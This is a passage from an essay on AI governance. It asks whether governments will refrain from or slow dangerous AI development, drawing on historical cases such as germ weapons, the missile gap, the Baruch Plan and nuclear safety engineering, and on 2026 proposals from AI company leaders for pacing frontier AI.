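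Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that helps build its successors, and control over the pace of the most advanced systems. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are so great. He adds that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely, and that it would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The value of that promise depends on what evidence would change the company's mind.

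*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on the same day as Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) supports regulation but opposes letting the companies police themselves. Karpf had pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

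It is reasonable to suspect regulatory capture. A rule that makes every company wait before using a new model to build the next one would slow the leader, but it might also keep smaller rivals behind. However, a company can profit from a warning that is true, so evidence of capture would not show how dangerous AI is.

Politicians find the danger harder to believe because the people who know most about these systems have a financial interest in the rules, and officials who distrust them have few other experts with the same access. By October, lawmakers in Washington saw the industry's leaders as a serious political liability (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American AI legislation had largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in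 January.

The calls to slow down show that many people who build AI take the danger seriously. They are weak evidence that governments will.

### Could states do without it?

Germ weapons were easy for the United States to give up because it had nuclear weapons and nerve gas instead. Germ weapons also had no customers, so hardly anyone outside the programme lost money when it closed.

AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic has told investors that its potential market exceeds $30 trillion. The company is about to sell shares and benefits from a high estimate, but even a small fraction of that sum would far exceed what any government lost by giving up biological weapons.

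States would only have to forgo the AI systems most likely to escape control. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that ordinary standards and audits can deal with most uses, and reserves measures such as capability thresholds and kill switches for the extreme ones. States have divided a technology this way before. Many countries run nuclear power stations under inspection without building bombs, and the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere while allowing them underground.

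Peaceful and dangerous uses are harder to separate with AI than with nuclear technology. A power station and a warhead are different objects, but the same AI model might both design a drug and break into a hospital's computers. Developers also don't know in advance how capable a system has to be before they can no longer control it.

Rendall quotes an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. Suppose a company worth $10 billion could be worth $50 billion on the next rung. If it counts an explosion only as losing all its money, climbing raises its expected value as long as the chance of an explosion is below 80 per cent. Anyone who also counted the deaths would stop much earlier, and a government has more reason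 than a company to count them.

The premise that states can do without dangerous AI therefore looks weak if it means giving up the most capable systems permanently. It is more plausible if it means delaying them. A country that waited three years for a new generation of AI could keep using the current one, and would lose only what the new systems would have added during that time.

### Can rivals trust or check each other?

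Governments have often been wrong about what their rivals were doing. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two American crash programmes to beat an opponent who was hardly competing.

The first was the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists joined the American project because they feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Germany decided against a large programme in June 1942, but the Americans did not know this. In its peak year, their project cost 0.4 per cent of the country's output. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and he was the only scientist to resign for that reason.

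The second was the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who worked on the problem, recalled that the new estimate in 1961 was four, when the United States had about forty. The government classified the estimate above Top Secret, so few people could learn that the gap did not exist.

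Belfield picked these cases as warnings and does not say how common such mistakes are. Governments have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. A reader of the essay objected that the bomb scientists were right to hurry, given what they knew and how terrible a Nazi monopoly would have been. Belfield agrees that their decision was defensible at the time.

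More worryingly, better information did not stop either programme. By the time it arrived, both programmes had money, staff and new purposes. The United States still finished and used its bomb, and kept building missiles after 1961. Accurate information about a rival is probably most useful before a crash programme starts.

The same mistake may be happening with AI. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. The technology industry does much of the lobbying. China's silence is not conclusive, since it would also say nothing about a secret programme, but a project of that size would be hard to hide at present.

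Training the most advanced AI systems would be hard to hide because it takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Hatz's review of 43 studies reports Baker's argument that verifying AI agreements could be about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on this hardware. Other researchers point out that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation for inspectors to detect. Counting chips also cannot stop the spread of a finished model once someone has released it for anyone to copy.

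The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt, argues in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that governments should build an "Off Switch" for AI, meaning the technical means, laws and institutions to stop dangerous development if they decide to. People who oppose a halt could still support having the option, much as the employees' letter asked for tools without asking to use them yet.

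This kind of verification may only work for a short time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If a dangerous system needed 100,000 chips today and that number halved every year, in ten years it would need about a hundred, which would fit in an ordinary office building.

Every capable developer would also have to refrain, since a country that gave up dangerous AI would still be exposed to everyone else's. If ten developers could build a dangerous system and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back is about 35 per cent.

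An agreement must also look fair to the country that is behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control the raw materials for atomic energy and all dangerous nuclear work. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An agreement that froze AI development at its current level would invite the same objection from China.

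The same study finds that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other states from acquiring the weapons. If the same holds for AI, an agreement will probably have to wait until the United States and China both think the danger applies to them.

### The case for engineering

If governments rarely abstain from dangerous weapons, it may be more realistic to ask them for better engineering. They have made such improvements many times. Armies began firing gas in shells instead of releasing it from cylinders, governments moved nuclear tests underground, and engineers fitted warheads with switches that lightning could not close. The nuclear improvements did not require the armed services to give up their weapons. No American warhead has caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and accidents became much rarer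 after 1968.

Amodei applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so building AI is not like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He also thinks competition can help spread safety practices. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies often become more interested in those practices as a result.

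This argument is strong and fits the history better than the hope that states will refrain. But the engineers had many accidents to learn from, and at Goldsboro a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion. They also understood the physics of their weapons better than AI developers understand their systems. The worst AI failure might leave developers no chance to try again.

Engineering and abstention can also serve the same goal. Ending airborne alert meant giving up something the Air Force had valued, and it probably prevented more accidents than the early safety devices did. Amodei's speed limits would similarly require companies to give up some progress to leave time for safety work.

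### Do weapons make poor comparisons?

Some critics think these comparisons are misleading, because weapons exist to do harm and people build AI mostly for peaceful uses. If AI is more like electricity or the steam engine, the relevant history is one of accidents, insurance, inspectors and gradual regulation. Makrehchi observes that earlier technological upheavals eventually became governable. Civilian technology may even offer better examples of restraint. Many countries ban human cloning, for instance, although few had much to gain from allowing it.

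The choice of comparison affects what one should expect. But industrial history gives little support either to the argument that states will refrain from dangerous AI, since governments mostly regulated factories and railways after people had died, and kept using both. Makrehchi also compares AI with nuclear technology in one respect, that its worst failures might be irreversible.

As Hatz argues, many uses of the nuclear comparison don't require close similarity, and the differences can be informative. Many researchers have considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They learned from the comparison that software changes too fast and is too hard to monitor for a direct copy to work.

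Predicting what states will do with AI from what they did with earlier weapons would require AI to resemble those weapons in the ways that mattered, and none of these uses makes such a prediction. A few clear counterexamples are enough to challenge the general claim that states give up what endangers them, whether or not those examples resemble AI. But a pessimist who says that states will certainly race to develop AI is also making a prediction, which depends just as much on the resemblance.

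Between 1944 and 1951, according to a study Hatz reviews, governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including surrendering atomic energy to an international body. The proposals failed as the Cold War set in. If an AI disaster creates a similar opening, it may be just as brief, which would leave negotiators little time to work out how to count AI chips.
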